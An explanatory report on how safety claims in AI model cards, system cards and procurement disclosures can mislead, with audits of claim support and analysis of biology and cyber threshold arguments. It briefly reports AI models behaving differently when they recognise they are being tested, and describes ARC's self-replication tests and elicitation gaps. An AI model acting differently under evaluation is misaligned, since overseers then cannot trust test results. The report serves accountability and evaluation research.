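# Accuracy of Safety Claims in AI Model Cards and Government Procurement Disclosures

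## What model cards and procurement disclosures claim, and how a claim can mislead

Companies that build artificial intelligence publish model cards, which describe their models and the safety tests they ran. Companies that sell AI to governments describe such tests in bids, forms and contracts. A safety claim is a statement in any of these documents that a model lacks a dangerous ability, behaves acceptably, or has adequate safeguards. Few readers can rerun the tests, so they rely on companies to report them accurately. Most of the public evidence about the accuracy of these reports comes from the United States.

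### Who writes the documents and who relies on them

A model card is a document published with an AI model that states its intended use, test results and limits. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), nearly all of them at Google, proposed the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. They described a record of one or two pages under nine headings, from the model's version to a list of caveats, and had image and text classifiers in mind. They worried that a good average score can hide bad results for particular groups of people, so they asked for results for each group, with confidence intervals where possible. One of their two sample cards covered a classifier for toxic comments. The classifier's first version had performed poorly on text containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and its fifth did better, which they took as a reason for developers to update the card with every release.

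Mitchell and colleagues hoped model cards would reach engineers choosing a model, organisations deciding whether to adopt one, policymakers, and people affected by a model's decisions. Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej note in *Model Cards Revisited* (2025) that in practice the readers are often developers themselves.

*FactSheets* (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues, 2018), from a team at IBM, had made a similar proposal slightly earlier. It borrowed from the supplier's declaration of conformity, in which a manufacturer gives written assurance that its product meets a standard. Such declarations are often voluntary, and the supplier does the testing itself, although US rules require an approved laboratory to test children's products. IBM's version would cover a whole AI service, which may combine several models, and the company selling the service would fill it in for its customers. Because a supplier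 could choose metrics and test conditions that flatter its product, the paper called for the industry to standardise both.

A procurement disclosure is whatever a vendor tells a government buyer about an AI product in a bid, form, attachment or contract. Its closest predecessor is IBM's FactSheet proposal, and the GovAI Coalition, a group of US local governments, also calls its vendor form a FactSheet. Vendors sometimes write disclosures about models that other companies built, so a county purchasing officer may be reading a vendor's summary of a developer's model card. Unlike the reader of a public card, the officer can ask questions before signing and write the answers into the contract.

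System cards came after model cards. In February 2022 Meta published a prototype for the system that ranks posts in the Instagram feed. Meta explained in *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) that the same image classifier might flag harmful content in one product and recommend posts in another, so a card for the classifier alone leaves out what matters to users. The accompanying paper, *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning* (Alsallakh, Cheema and colleagues, 2022), proposed an overview of a system's components, how they interact and how they use data.

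The developers of large language models kept the term "system card" but use it for a longer document on a model as deployed, with its safeguards, its safety tests and the reasons for release. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023) credits both earlier formats and covers usage policies, access controls and monitoring, but most of it describes risks and tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 opens with the evaluations that the company's own safety policy requires. Anthropic (2026) also condenses the cards into short summaries on its Transparency Hub, and any of these summaries could omit a qualification that appears in the full card.

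The developer's own staff write these cards. *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes David Robinson, who says he led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports until he resigned in protest in 2026. Companies also do much of the testing internally, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. In all three kinds of document, the writer has an interest in what the reader concludes. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged at the start that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of its creators, and they doubted that any standard format would soon prevent misleading results, intended or not.

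### The five parts of a safety claim

A full safety claim includes the object tested, the test, the result, the standard of comparison and the conclusion. One claim in the GPT-4 card contains all five. Before release, OpenAI gave the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, access to test whether the model could copy itself and gather resources without human help.

| Part | What it tells the reader | The GPT-4 example |
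| --- | --- | --- |
| Object | Which version, with which safeguards | Several early versions, without extra training for the task |
| Test | What the testers did, and under what conditions | ARC connected the model to a program that let it run code and delegate to copies of itself, then set tasks such as a phishing attack on a chosen person |
| Result | What happened | The model was ineffective at replicating itself |
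| Standard | What the result is measured against | The ability to replicate, acquire resources and avoid shutdown outside the laboratory |
| Conclusion | What the writer infers | The "current model" is "probably not yet capable" of this |

The conclusion appears in the overview at the front of the card. Twelve pages later, OpenAI explained that ARC never had the final version, which had improvements relevant to the ability in question, such as longer context and better problem-solving. OpenAI also said that a reliable judgement about the released model would need new experiments on that model, including fine-tuning (additional training) by ARC. OpenAI therefore disclosed what a careful reader needed, but someone who stopped at the overview could easily have mistaken a finding about early versions for a finding about the product.

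### Five ways a true sentence misleads

Suppose an invented company, Larkfield, sells a county a chatbot that answers residents' questions about housing benefits. Every sentence in Larkfield's bid is true.

A safety claim can mislead by describing a different version of the product from the one the buyer will receive. Suppose a vendor tells a county, "Outside experts tested our assistant and found no serious faults." The experts tested the March version, but the county will get the September version, which runs on a different model and can search the web. *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports* (2026), an article in a newsletter on AI documentation, describes both kinds of change. A vendor can replace the underlying model while the product looks the same, or it can add tools to an unchanged model, in which case the model card stays correct but the risks change. The word "model"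 can also be ambiguous. The article notes that GPT-5, as OpenAI released it in August 2025, combined a fast model, a reasoning model, smaller fallback models and a router that chose among them, and that the main evaluations covered only some of these.

**Missing test conditions.** Larkfield states that "the assistant refused 99% of harmful requests" but does not mention that each request was a single blunt question. In a November 2026 research post, which Ryan summarises in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Anthropic warned about this problem and wrote that a safety claim is only as sound as the evaluation behind it. People extract harmful information by escalating gradually, and a model that handles the first message well may fail by the fifth. Scores also change with details as small as the order of the answer options.

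**A claim can mislead by leaving out a comparison.** Suppose a county discloses that its assistant "gave wrong advice in only 4% of test cases," but its own clerks give wrong advice in 1% of the same cases. The word "only" implies that 4% is low without comparing it to anything. Anthropic included a comparison in its card for Claude Sonnet 5, where it wrote that the model poses "very low alignment risk, though higher than for previous Sonnet models." Alignment risk is roughly the danger that a model acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it. Without the part after the comma, Anthropic's statement would still be true, but readers wouldn't learn that the risk had increased.

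**A claim can mislead by leaving out bad results.** The sentence "The assistant passed our tests for privacy, fraud and self-harm" omits two other tests that Larkfield ran, both of which the assistant failed. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) accepts that developers have an incentive to disclose selectively, and it recommends outside audits and checks by the platforms that host models. It also discusses "safetywashing", where an organisation reports metrics that give an appearance of safety without improving it. A refusal rate can be such a metric. In one of Anthropic's examples, from the post that Ryan covered, a chatbot that refuses every question about suicide scores perfectly on refusals but leaves a person in crisis without help. Arnold and colleagues suggested letting suppliers add test results to a FactSheet later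 but never remove any. Selection does less harm when the writer admits to it, as OpenAI did when it said that the sample exchanges in the GPT-4 card were cherry-picked to illustrate risks.

**A test that found no failures is taken as proof that none exist.** Larkfield runs 300 test conversations in which the assistant never reveals another resident's personal data, and the technical attachment reports this accurately. A reader of the attachment, or Larkfield's own sales staff, restates this as "the assistant does not reveal personal data". This error is probably the hardest of the five to notice, because the test results show no failures.

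### What 300 clean tests show

Let p be the true failure rate, the share of conversations in which the assistant would reveal someone's data. If the tests are independent, the chance that all n pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. At any higher failure rate, the chance of at least one failure in n tests is more than 95%.

Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper bound is about 3/n.

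For Larkfield, 3/300 is 1%. An assistant that fails in 1% of conversations would still pass all 300 tests about one time in twenty, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.049. Zero failures in 300 tests is therefore compatible with 10,000 failures in a million conversations. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but these tests cannot establish that. To support a claim of less than one failure per million conversations, Larkfield would need about three million tests without a failure.

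Even that reading is generous, because it assumes the tests were independent. Three hundred rewordings of ten questions provide much less information than 300 unrelated conversations. More seriously, the bound holds only if the tests resemble real use. If Larkfield's testers were polite and asked about benefits, the result does not cover a resident who tries to extract a neighbour's address.

Unlike most products, AI models can behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. Anthropic found in its 2026 Risk Report that its models sometimes did this, and it acknowledged that this may happen more often than researchers can detect, as Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. Running more tests of the same kind would not solve the problem, because they would still measure only how the model behaves in tests.

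*The Evaluation Differential* (2026) proposes that developers describe testing and deployment contexts separately, and narrow their claims where a model's behaviour differs between the two. Each claim in a system card would have an identifier in a public register, so that one claim could be revised after an audit without rewriting the whole report. The paper acknowledges two weaknesses. A developer that alone defines "deployment" keeps the advantage it has now, and companies may reword their claims until nothing contradicts them. To address the rewording, the paper suggests reporting how far each claim has been narrowed from the original, though readers would still have to notice the change.

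The 3/n rule is often unsuitable for dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could help cause severe harm. These evaluations need to establish whether a determined expert could get that help even once. The answer depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to draw out a model's full ability. ARC could not fine-tune GPT-4, and OpenAI acknowledged that fine-tuning might have changed the outcome. A hundred failures by under-equipped testers are weak evidence of what a better-equipped team would achieve.

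### Complete, verifiable, accurate, not misleading

People who call a model card inaccurate can mean four different things, and the evidence for each is different.

A document is complete if it contains the information its readers need. Puhlfürß and colleagues examined ten model cards and found that all of them described the quality of the data, process or results, but only one explained measures to make the model safer or more robust. In *EvalCards*, Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) filled in their own template for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small language model, but had no safety evaluation to enter. Such gaps are easy to count, but every claim in a complete card could still be false.

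A claim is verifiable if an outsider can check it. Dhar and colleagues, who reviewed 68 papers on how developers report evaluations, concluded that developers should report each score with its benchmark, its metric and the way the testers prompted the model. For Qwen3-4B-Base, they could not enter a metric for six of eleven capability benchmarks. Outsiders can check some claims without access to the developer's records. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026) calls a claim "prompt-testable" if someone can write prompts whose answers provide evidence about it. For example, testers can use prompts to check the claim that an assistant refuses to write phishing emails, but no prompt would show whether the developer's staff review flagged conversations within a day.

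A safety claim is accurate if the tests it reports took place, on the system it names, with the results it gives. Accuracy is separate from verifiability. A developer may accurately report a confidential test that no outsider can repeat, and outsiders may be able to check a claim and find that it is false.

An accurate claim can still mislead if it leaves its intended reader with a false belief. Larkfield's five statements are all accurate, but each would leave a purchasing officer with a false or unsupported belief. Much depends on the reader, since a statistician knows that "no failures in 300 tests" does not rule out later failures, and a busy official may not. American consumer-protection law's own tests for deception also consider the impression a statement leaves. To judge whether a card misleads, a researcher needs the underlying test records and an idea of what the reader took from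 it, but few people outside the company have the records.

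## Studies that count how many model card claims are supported

Researchers without access to a developer's test records can still examine its published model cards. Some have checked whether each claim in a card comes with evidence, and others have counted the topics that cards cover. Audits of both kinds have found that developers document safety less well than most other subjects, but neither kind can establish whether a claim is true.

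### Auditing claims one at a time

In *From Claims to Compliance*, a 2026 paper from the International Conference on Machine Learning, Mahule rated 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment. The claims came from 68 model cards on Hugging Face, a public model-sharing website, and 24 reports by HELM, a Stanford project that runs standard tests on language models. On a three-point scale aligned with OECD policy work, 38.1% of the claims were well supported, 20.1% were unsubstantiated, and the remaining 41.8% were in between. Safety claims did worst, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsubstantiated.

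These percentages depend on how the coder applied the three ratings. Mahule is the sole author, and the abstract neither defines the ratings nor gives a measure of agreement between coders. The middle group is the largest, and a more generous coder who moved a quarter of it up would raise the well-supported share from 38% to nearly 49%. The sample also includes HELM, whose researchers report on other people's models and have different interests from developers, so the 38.1% does not describe developers alone.

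Mahule gives an interval of 33.5% to 42.8% around the main figure, calculated by bootstrapping, in which a computer draws many new samples from the original data and recalculates the share each time. This is almost exactly the interval one would expect from 412 unrelated claims. But the claims came from 92 documents, an average of four or five from each, and a writer who supports one claim probably supports the next, so the true uncertainty is likely larger. It could be much larger for safety claims, because the two safety percentages are consistent with a group of as few as 57 claims. At that size, the 26.3% would have a margin of about 11 points either way.

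Chaudhury's *From Claim to Check*, also a single-author study, instead tested whether a reader could validate each of 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 developers, using only the information that the developer had released with the claim. About 13 (21%) passed. Most of the others failed because the wording was ambiguous, the developer had not fully described the test, or readers had no access to the material needed to repeat it. Chaudhury presents the audit as a proof of concept and points out that outsiders, including government buyers, often have little besides such claims to go on.

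The 21% figure does not contradict Mahule's 38.1%, because the two audits applied different rubrics to different documents. A developer can cite a detailed evaluation for a claim but withhold the prompts a reader would need to repeat the evaluation.

An average over many documents also does not show how a developer spreads its evidence within one card. Khuu, Lacroix and colleagues examined this for OpenAI's GPT-5 system card, published in August 2025, in *Safety First! Modelling Requirements from GPT-5 System Card using Lightweight Safety Models*. Two annotators, one with a background in AI safety and one in machine learning, extracted 74 claims and settled their differences with a third expert in about ten hours of meetings. They then inferred from these claims 22 requirements that OpenAI seemed to be trying to meet, such as "GPT-5 shall be fair".

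They drew some of these requirements as diagrams, with a conclusion at the top, the strategy for reaching it below, and the evidence at the bottom. The diagram for fairness has one box at each level: the conclusion that GPT-5 is fair, the strategy of testing it for bias, and the result of one benchmark (a standard set of test questions) called BBQ. OpenAI gave the scores without defining fairness. In contrast, 29 of the 74 claims concerned chemical and biological capabilities, but the support for these was uneven. OpenAI made three lines of argument about biology that it did not make about chemistry, where its case relied on a single assessment and on the model's safeguards. For another requirement, on users who become emotionally dependent on the model, OpenAI offered no evidence and said only that it intended to do more research.

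Nine of the 22 requirements compare GPT-5 with earlier models, for example on how often it deceives users or states falsehoods. Such claims are easy to support with numbers, but they don't show whether the new model is good enough, since a model can improve on a poor predecessor and still fail often.

However, the researchers reconstructed the requirements themselves, and OpenAI might not recognise all of them. One is that GPT-5 "shall maximize its self-improvement capabilities within a defined scope". This is a strange aim to attribute to OpenAI, which tests for self-improvement because it considers the ability dangerous. Khuu and colleagues acknowledge that they would need to interview the card's writers to check their reading. They give no statistic for how often the annotators agreed. They do not extend their results to other cards, although they report that the findings fit their earlier,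 preliminary work on cards from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

### Counting the topics that cards cover

Checking whether a card mentions a topic is quicker than judging its claims, so studies that count topics can include far more cards. *What's Documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) analysed 32,000 cards. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) cites that study as evidence that documentation on Hugging Face is representative of the field, and takes its own sample of 100 cards from the site.

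They rated each card on 11 topics as detailed, mentioned only, or absent. More than 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture, computing requirements and evaluation metrics. About 65% covered safety evaluation and about 60% covered bias and fairness, often superficially. Only about 20% covered interpretability, or how well people can understand why the model produces its outputs. The cards also used 947 different section titles, including 97 for usage information. With so many titles, software that searches for a standard heading will miss a lot of text.

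That may partly explain why *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (2026) found a much lower share. It covers about 98,000 models, of which only 9,555 (9.76%) had an entry for safety risks in their AI bill of materials, a machine-readable list of a model's components and properties. But no model had an entry for intended use, which many developers do describe in their cards, so the low safety figure probably reflects both cards with no safety text and cards whose safety text was missed. The true share of Hugging Face models with some safety documentation could be well above 10%, and a sample of 100 cards is too small to determine that share.

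Mamirov and colleagues also scored the documentation of 50 models. Their software searched the web for documentation on each model, then three language models voted on whether each item was detailed, mentioned or absent. xAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Meta earned about 80% of the available points, while most providers earned less than 60%. Documentation on deception was especially poor, with the 50 models losing 148 of the 200 points available for it.

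These scores reflect choices that another team might have made differently. Safety evaluation and critical risks together account for 45 points out of 100, but a developer gets only one point for reporting the results of red teaming, in which testers try to make the model misbehave, and two for describing the model's inputs. Mamirov and colleagues report no comparison between the language models' votes and human judgements. They say the scheme has 23 items, but their table lists 36. They accept that providers might write documentation to raise their scores and argue that demanding detail makes this harder. A developer could still earn full marks with a detailed account of a badly designed test.

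The best-known scores of this kind come from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), which rates companies rather than individual cards. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Stanford CRFM, 2025) rated 13 companies on 100 indicators. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but the two averages are not directly comparable because the researchers changed the indicators for the first time (Stanford University, 2025). They made several indicators stricter and scored four companies for the first time, including xAI and DeepSeek.

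*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that companies were most opaque about their training data, their computing power, and how people use their models after release. Companies that had signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI scored above the average. The code may have led them to disclose more, or companies already willing to disclose may have been more willing to sign it. The five scored members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, scored in the middle. The researchers suggest that big companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but gain little from a high one.

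Developers earn points on the index by disclosing information. One indicator in Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* covers what developers pay for licensed data. A developer can earn the point by describing the payment terms or by stating that its contracts forbid it to describe them. This is a reasonable way to measure openness, but a purchasing officer can learn little from a high total about whether a company's safety claims are accurate.

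### How Evaluation Cards work

Readers often cannot tell how a developer obtained a test score in a model card, or whether anyone else got the same result. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) built an online tool to help with this. The tool collects test results from a shared repository, along with benchmark descriptions and basic facts about each model, so developers do not have to fill in another form. It then matches up names, since the same model may be listed as "gpt-4" in one source and "OpenAI GPT-4" in another. The tool is unrelated to the similarly named *EvalCards* template by Dhar and colleagues.

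Next, the tool places each score on a path with up to five levels: a family of related benchmarks, a collection, a single benchmark, a part of that benchmark, and the metric. Reuel and colleagues give the example of a claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on MATH, a set of mathematics problems. The path shows that this score covers much less than "MATH" suggests, because it is the model's accuracy on the advanced part of one benchmark, MATH-500, in a collection by the company Artificial Analysis.

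The tool attaches four signals to the results. Reuel and colleagues applied it to 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks in June 2026 and found large gaps on every signal.

| Signal | Question for the reader | What the software checks | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reproducibility | Could someone else rerun the test? | Whether the report gives the model's randomness setting and maximum output length, plus the plan and limits for tests of AI agents | 96.5% of results lacked at least one of these |
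| Completeness | Is there enough context to interpret the score? | How many of 28 fields about the benchmark have entries | The median benchmark scored 10.7% |
| Provenance | Who reported the result? | Whether it came from the developer or an outside party | Only one party had reported results for 98.2% of pairings of a model with a benchmark |
| Comparability | Do different reports agree? | Whether scores differ by more than a 5% threshold | 94 of 181 groups of scores from several organisations did |

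The tool shows researchers which settings are missing, and shows policymakers a plain sentence instead, such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." Reuel and colleagues compared the tool with 15 earlier formats and systems, including the STREAM reporting standard, and found that none had all of the tool's functions.

Developers' own reports were the least reproducible. For the 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark where both a developer and an outsider had reported results, the outsiders gave 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers gave none. These omissions matter because scores can vary widely. Three organisations' scores for GPT-5 on MATH-500 ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%.

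The median completeness score of 10.7% is weaker evidence. The tool had full descriptions of only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. Of the benchmarks on which GPT-5 had results, those with a description scored 93% for completeness and the rest scored 11%. Since most benchmarks had no description, the median probably reflects how many descriptions the tool had collected more than how well anyone documents their tests. The tool also matched only 77.4% of benchmark names correctly in a check of 200, and Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong match can make two different tests look like conflicting reports of one.

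Developers were the only source for 0.8% of the pairings that involved safety benchmarks, compared with 15.1% for tests of AI agents. This seems to favour safety claims, but the tool includes only published results that it can collect. If a developer runs a confidential biology test and reports only the conclusion in its system card, the test won't appear in these figures.

### Complete records and false claims

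Reuel and colleagues warn that their own tool could aid safetywashing. A developer might present a high completeness score as proof of a good evaluation, when the score measures only how well someone documented it. They therefore assign no grades or pass marks, though they admit that they cannot fully prevent this misreading. The tool does display a percentage on each model's page, for example "36%, 14 / 39 reported". The EvalEval Coalition, the research group behind the tool, advises policymakers in its guide to treat a low number as a sign that claims are hard to verify. That is good advice, but an official who follows it may also take a high number as a sign that the model is safe.

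Larkfield, the invented chatbot vendor, could publish every prompt, setting and score behind its 99% refusal rate. Even with that complete record, the county would learn almost nothing about how the chatbot responds to a determined user, because the test used blunt questions. Researchers who score vendors' forms for local governments face the same difficulty, since a vendor can answer fully while describing a poor test.

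An unsupported claim may still be true, so Mahule's 28.1% does not measure how many safety claims are false. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* reports that outsiders could test 29 of 56 safety claims in the cards for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The researchers found counterexamples to six of the nine claims they could test by looking for refusals. A counterexample disproves a claim that a model never does something, but not a claim that it rarely does.

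The officials responsible for enforcement may not have the skills for this kind of work. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026), which concerns disclosures about training data, argues that privacy and consumer-protection agencies probably lack the AI expertise to investigate complaints that a disclosure is misleading. Safety claims are unlikely to be easier to investigate, since an investigator may need to rerun a test as well as read about it.

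## Biology and cyber claims in the system cards of the largest developers

A developer's claims about biological weapons and cyber attack depend on its reasoning as well as its test results. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta have all set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they have said they will add safeguards or restrict a model. To argue that a new model is below a threshold, a developer usually chooses a test as a proxy for the danger, elicits the model's best performance, compares the score with a cutoff, and infers that the danger is absent. The argument can fail at any of these steps, even if every number in the system card is correct.

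### From a test score to "below the threshold"

Nobody can safely test whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon, so developers use proxies, such as multiple-choice questions about virology. A closer proxy is a human uplift trial, in which some people attempt a task with the model's help and others without it. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) covers seven developers and lists a trial for only one of them, Anthropic. In Anthropic's trial, participants in groups of eight to ten had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. This is more realistic than a quiz, but it measures planning, not laboratory work. With only nine people in each group, a conventional statistical test would reliably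 detect only a very large benefit, of about 1.4 standard deviations, and would often miss a moderate one.

Developers also have to elicit the model's best performance in these tests. Some have not, according to AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, published in June 2025 by Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks developers' safety practices. On one set of Meta's cyber tests, other researchers raised the score from 5% to 100% with better elicitation. Anthropic reached 0.21 with Claude Sonnet 3.6 on part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, although the testing non-profit METR had already reached 0.51 with the same model. Google DeepMind's score on its only test of AI research rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow several attempts.

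The number of attempts matters because someone who wants a dangerous answer can try again. If a model succeeds in 10% of independent attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

A low score is much weaker evidence of safety when elicitation is poor, but readers can't tell from the score alone whether it was. Suppose that before testing, a model is equally likely to have a dangerous ability or to lack it, and that a model without the ability scores low 95% of the time. A low score then reduces the chance that the model has the ability from 50% to 5% if good elicitation lets only 5% of dangerous models score low, but only to 34% if poor elicitation lets half of them score low.

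Stein-Perlman's main complaint was that developers reported strong scores but usually did not explain why those scores were compatible with safety. OpenAI said that its models were on the cusp of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats. Its o3 model did well on one of four biology tests and matched or beat human experts on the other three, but OpenAI did not say what result would have convinced it that o3 could already give novices that help. On cyberattacks, OpenAI said that its models did not do well enough on professional-level capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string. Its Deep Research system had solved 70% of them. Google DeepMind shared six multiple-choice results on Gemini 2.5 Pro's knowledge of dangerous weapons but gave no human scores for comparison.

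*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) gives an invented example of a simple threshold, based on a test of laboratory troubleshooting on which novices score 60%. The developer states in advance that a model scoring below 60% almost certainly lacks expert-level skill, because the test is easier than the real work. A score of 60% or more would be weak evidence that the model has the skill, and would lead to further tests.

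As models improve, they can score near the maximum on tests of this kind. Such a test is "saturated" and can no longer rule out dangerous capabilities. Anthropic said this about one of its biology tests when it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet. According to AI Lab Watch, Anthropic then reported in the Claude 4 card that its models were below the threshold, without mentioning the earlier warning. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes a similar case from 2026 in *Claude Opus 4.6*, when Opus 4.6 saturated Anthropic's cyber tests and the company still judged the risk acceptable. The judgement may have been right, but those tests could no longer support it.

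Stein-Perlman's evidence has limits. He says he chose his examples of poor elicitation because they were bad, and he accepts that some practices may be better justified than the published summaries suggest. Meta's model did not have dangerous cyber abilities, so Meta's conclusion was correct even though its argument was faulty. His criticism also dates from mid-2025, and developers have since changed their claims.

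### "Ruled out", "cannot rule out" and "treated as reached"

When a developer says it has ruled out an ability, that claim is false if the model has the ability. Google DeepMind stated in its model card for Gemini 3 Pro that the model had not reached any of the company's critical capability levels. Samadi (2026), in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, points out that readers of the card need a separate Google report to learn how the company defines those levels and how it tested for them.

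A developer that "cannot rule out" a dangerous ability has not determined whether the model has it. Anthropic used this wording for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, when it had not established that the model crossed its threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It released Opus 4 with the stricter safeguards that the threshold would require. Samadi considers this good practice because the uncertainty affected the decision and was not just a caveat. But poor tests could leave a developer unable to rule out danger in a harmless model, so the phrase gives little idea of how likely the danger is.

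When Anthropic writes that it "treats" a model as having an ability, it is reporting a decision to apply safeguards whether or not the model has it, so the claim to check is about the safeguards. Meta made a related argument for its Muse Spark model. According to Samadi, Meta judged that the model's chemical and biological abilities had probably reached a high-risk category, and that the remaining risk was acceptable with safeguards in place. A virology score cannot support the second judgement. For that, Meta needed evidence that the safeguards stop people who try hard to get around them.

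Developers sometimes say outright that a model has crossed a capability threshold. Buntz (2026) reported in *Anthropic doubles a science benchmark score with Fable 5.1* that OpenAI said in September 2026 that its Astra model had crossed its critical cyber threshold. Officials who compare several cards could easily read a statement that a model is "treated as having" crossed a threshold as the same kind of finding, or dismiss it as a formality.

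Under the policy it adopted in February 2026, Anthropic also puts less weight on thresholds for ruling abilities in or out and more on an overall assessment of risk, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of part of its Claude Mythos Preview card. This is a reasonable response to saturated tests, but it leaves outsiders with less to check, because they can compare a score with a threshold but cannot easily recompute an overall judgement.

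### The card for Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. In the executive summary of the system card, Anthropic makes claims about four dangerous abilities. It uses the labels CB-1 and CB-2 for the ability to help with known and novel chemical or biological weapons, respectively.

| Ability | Conclusion | Grounds given in the summary | Outside testing cited there |
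| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Known weapons (CB-1) | Treated as present | None stated | None |
| Novel weapons (CB-2) | Not treated as present | Results close to those of Claude Mythos 5.1, with several of the same weaknesses | None |
| Speeding up AI research | No sustained doubling of pace due to AI | Internal measures, and the model is far from replacing research staff | Findings "consistent with this determination" |
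| Cyber attack | No indication of novel offensive abilities | No bar stated; scores equal or exceed those of Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 on every reported test | None |

The CB-2 conclusion depends on Anthropic's judgment three weeks earlier, made with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 was below CB-2. In its June card for the predecessor, Mythos 5, Anthropic also judged that model to be below CB-2, but said that without safeguards it could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

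Arguing by comparison works well when the new model is weaker. Anthropic placed Claude Sonnet 5 below its threshold for AI research on the grounds that it was less capable than Mythos 5, and if the stronger model is below a threshold, the weaker one should be too. The argument is less reliable for a series of models that each differ "only modestly" from the last, because several modest gains can add up to a large one, and cards that compare each model only with its predecessor would not show this.

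New tests would help, but Anthropic seems to have added few. MCNAIR, an outside group that reviewed the Mythos 5.1 decision, found that the newest automated CB-2 test, an RNA sequence design task, dated from the Opus 4.8 card in May. It urged Anthropic to develop new tests with third parties, run more tests with human participants, and commission independent assessments of the risk.

Anthropic says the weaknesses that kept these models below CB-2 limit Opus 5.5's ability to substitute for scarce human experts. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5* examines the equivalent argument for Opus 5. That model did slightly better than Mythos 5 on virology but had less restrictive biology safeguards than Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. Anthropic argued that Opus 5 was limited because it wasted effort checking its own work and misjudged how much a task required. A skilled user might be able to correct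 both habits with better instructions, in which case they reflect elicitation more than the model's limits. Anthropic avoided part of this problem with Opus 5.5 by giving it the same biology safeguards as Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

The claim about AI research is harder to test than a claim about a quiz score because it concerns a whole company. A model could do very well on coding tests without doubling the pace of research. If coding took up 40% of the research effort and the model made it instantaneous, research would run only about 1.67 times as fast (1/0.6), since the other 60% would take as long as before. Anthropic also has to estimate how fast its staff would have worked without AI. In its summary, Anthropic gives no figure for the speed-up and says only that its internal measures do not show a sustained doubling.

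This is also the claim for which Anthropic cites outside testing. Its launch post, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), names METR and Frontier Design as external evaluators. METR had access to the model for ten business days and gave it five tasks. One was a low-budget version of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and another tested reasoning about concepts. METR (2026) tried to assess whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, or whether AI had already done so during the model's development. It said it had not set out to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies and had not assessed the model's alignment. Anthropic's phrase "consistent with this determination" is therefore fair, but a hurried reader could take it to mean that METR had confirmed the threshold decision.

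The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes updated thresholds for the automation of AI research and for novel weapons. "Below the threshold" in the September card may therefore refer to a different threshold than in a card from the spring.

The cyber claim is the least specific of the four. Opus 5.5 did at least as well as both comparison models on every cyber test in the card, and Anthropic says it sees "no indication" that the model can develop novel offensive capabilities. Anthropic does not say in the summary what would count as an indication, the gap Stein-Perlman described a year earlier. It gives more detail about the safeguards. They are about as hard to get around as Fable 5.1's, and Anthropic has temporarily set them to block more than it thinks necessary while it works on false alarms. It has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak,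 meaning a way past the safeguards that could allow the most serious harm.

Anthropic does include unfavorable results. In tests of Opus 5.5 as an agent, without the extra safeguards Anthropic applies in production, the model refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of any model compared. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic also acknowledges that current evaluations cannot find every potential failure before release.

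### Simula's analysis of the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card

*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research institute Simula, compares Anthropic's June 2026 card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. The June card covers Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are versions of one model with different safeguards. Simula studied the documentation and did not test the models.

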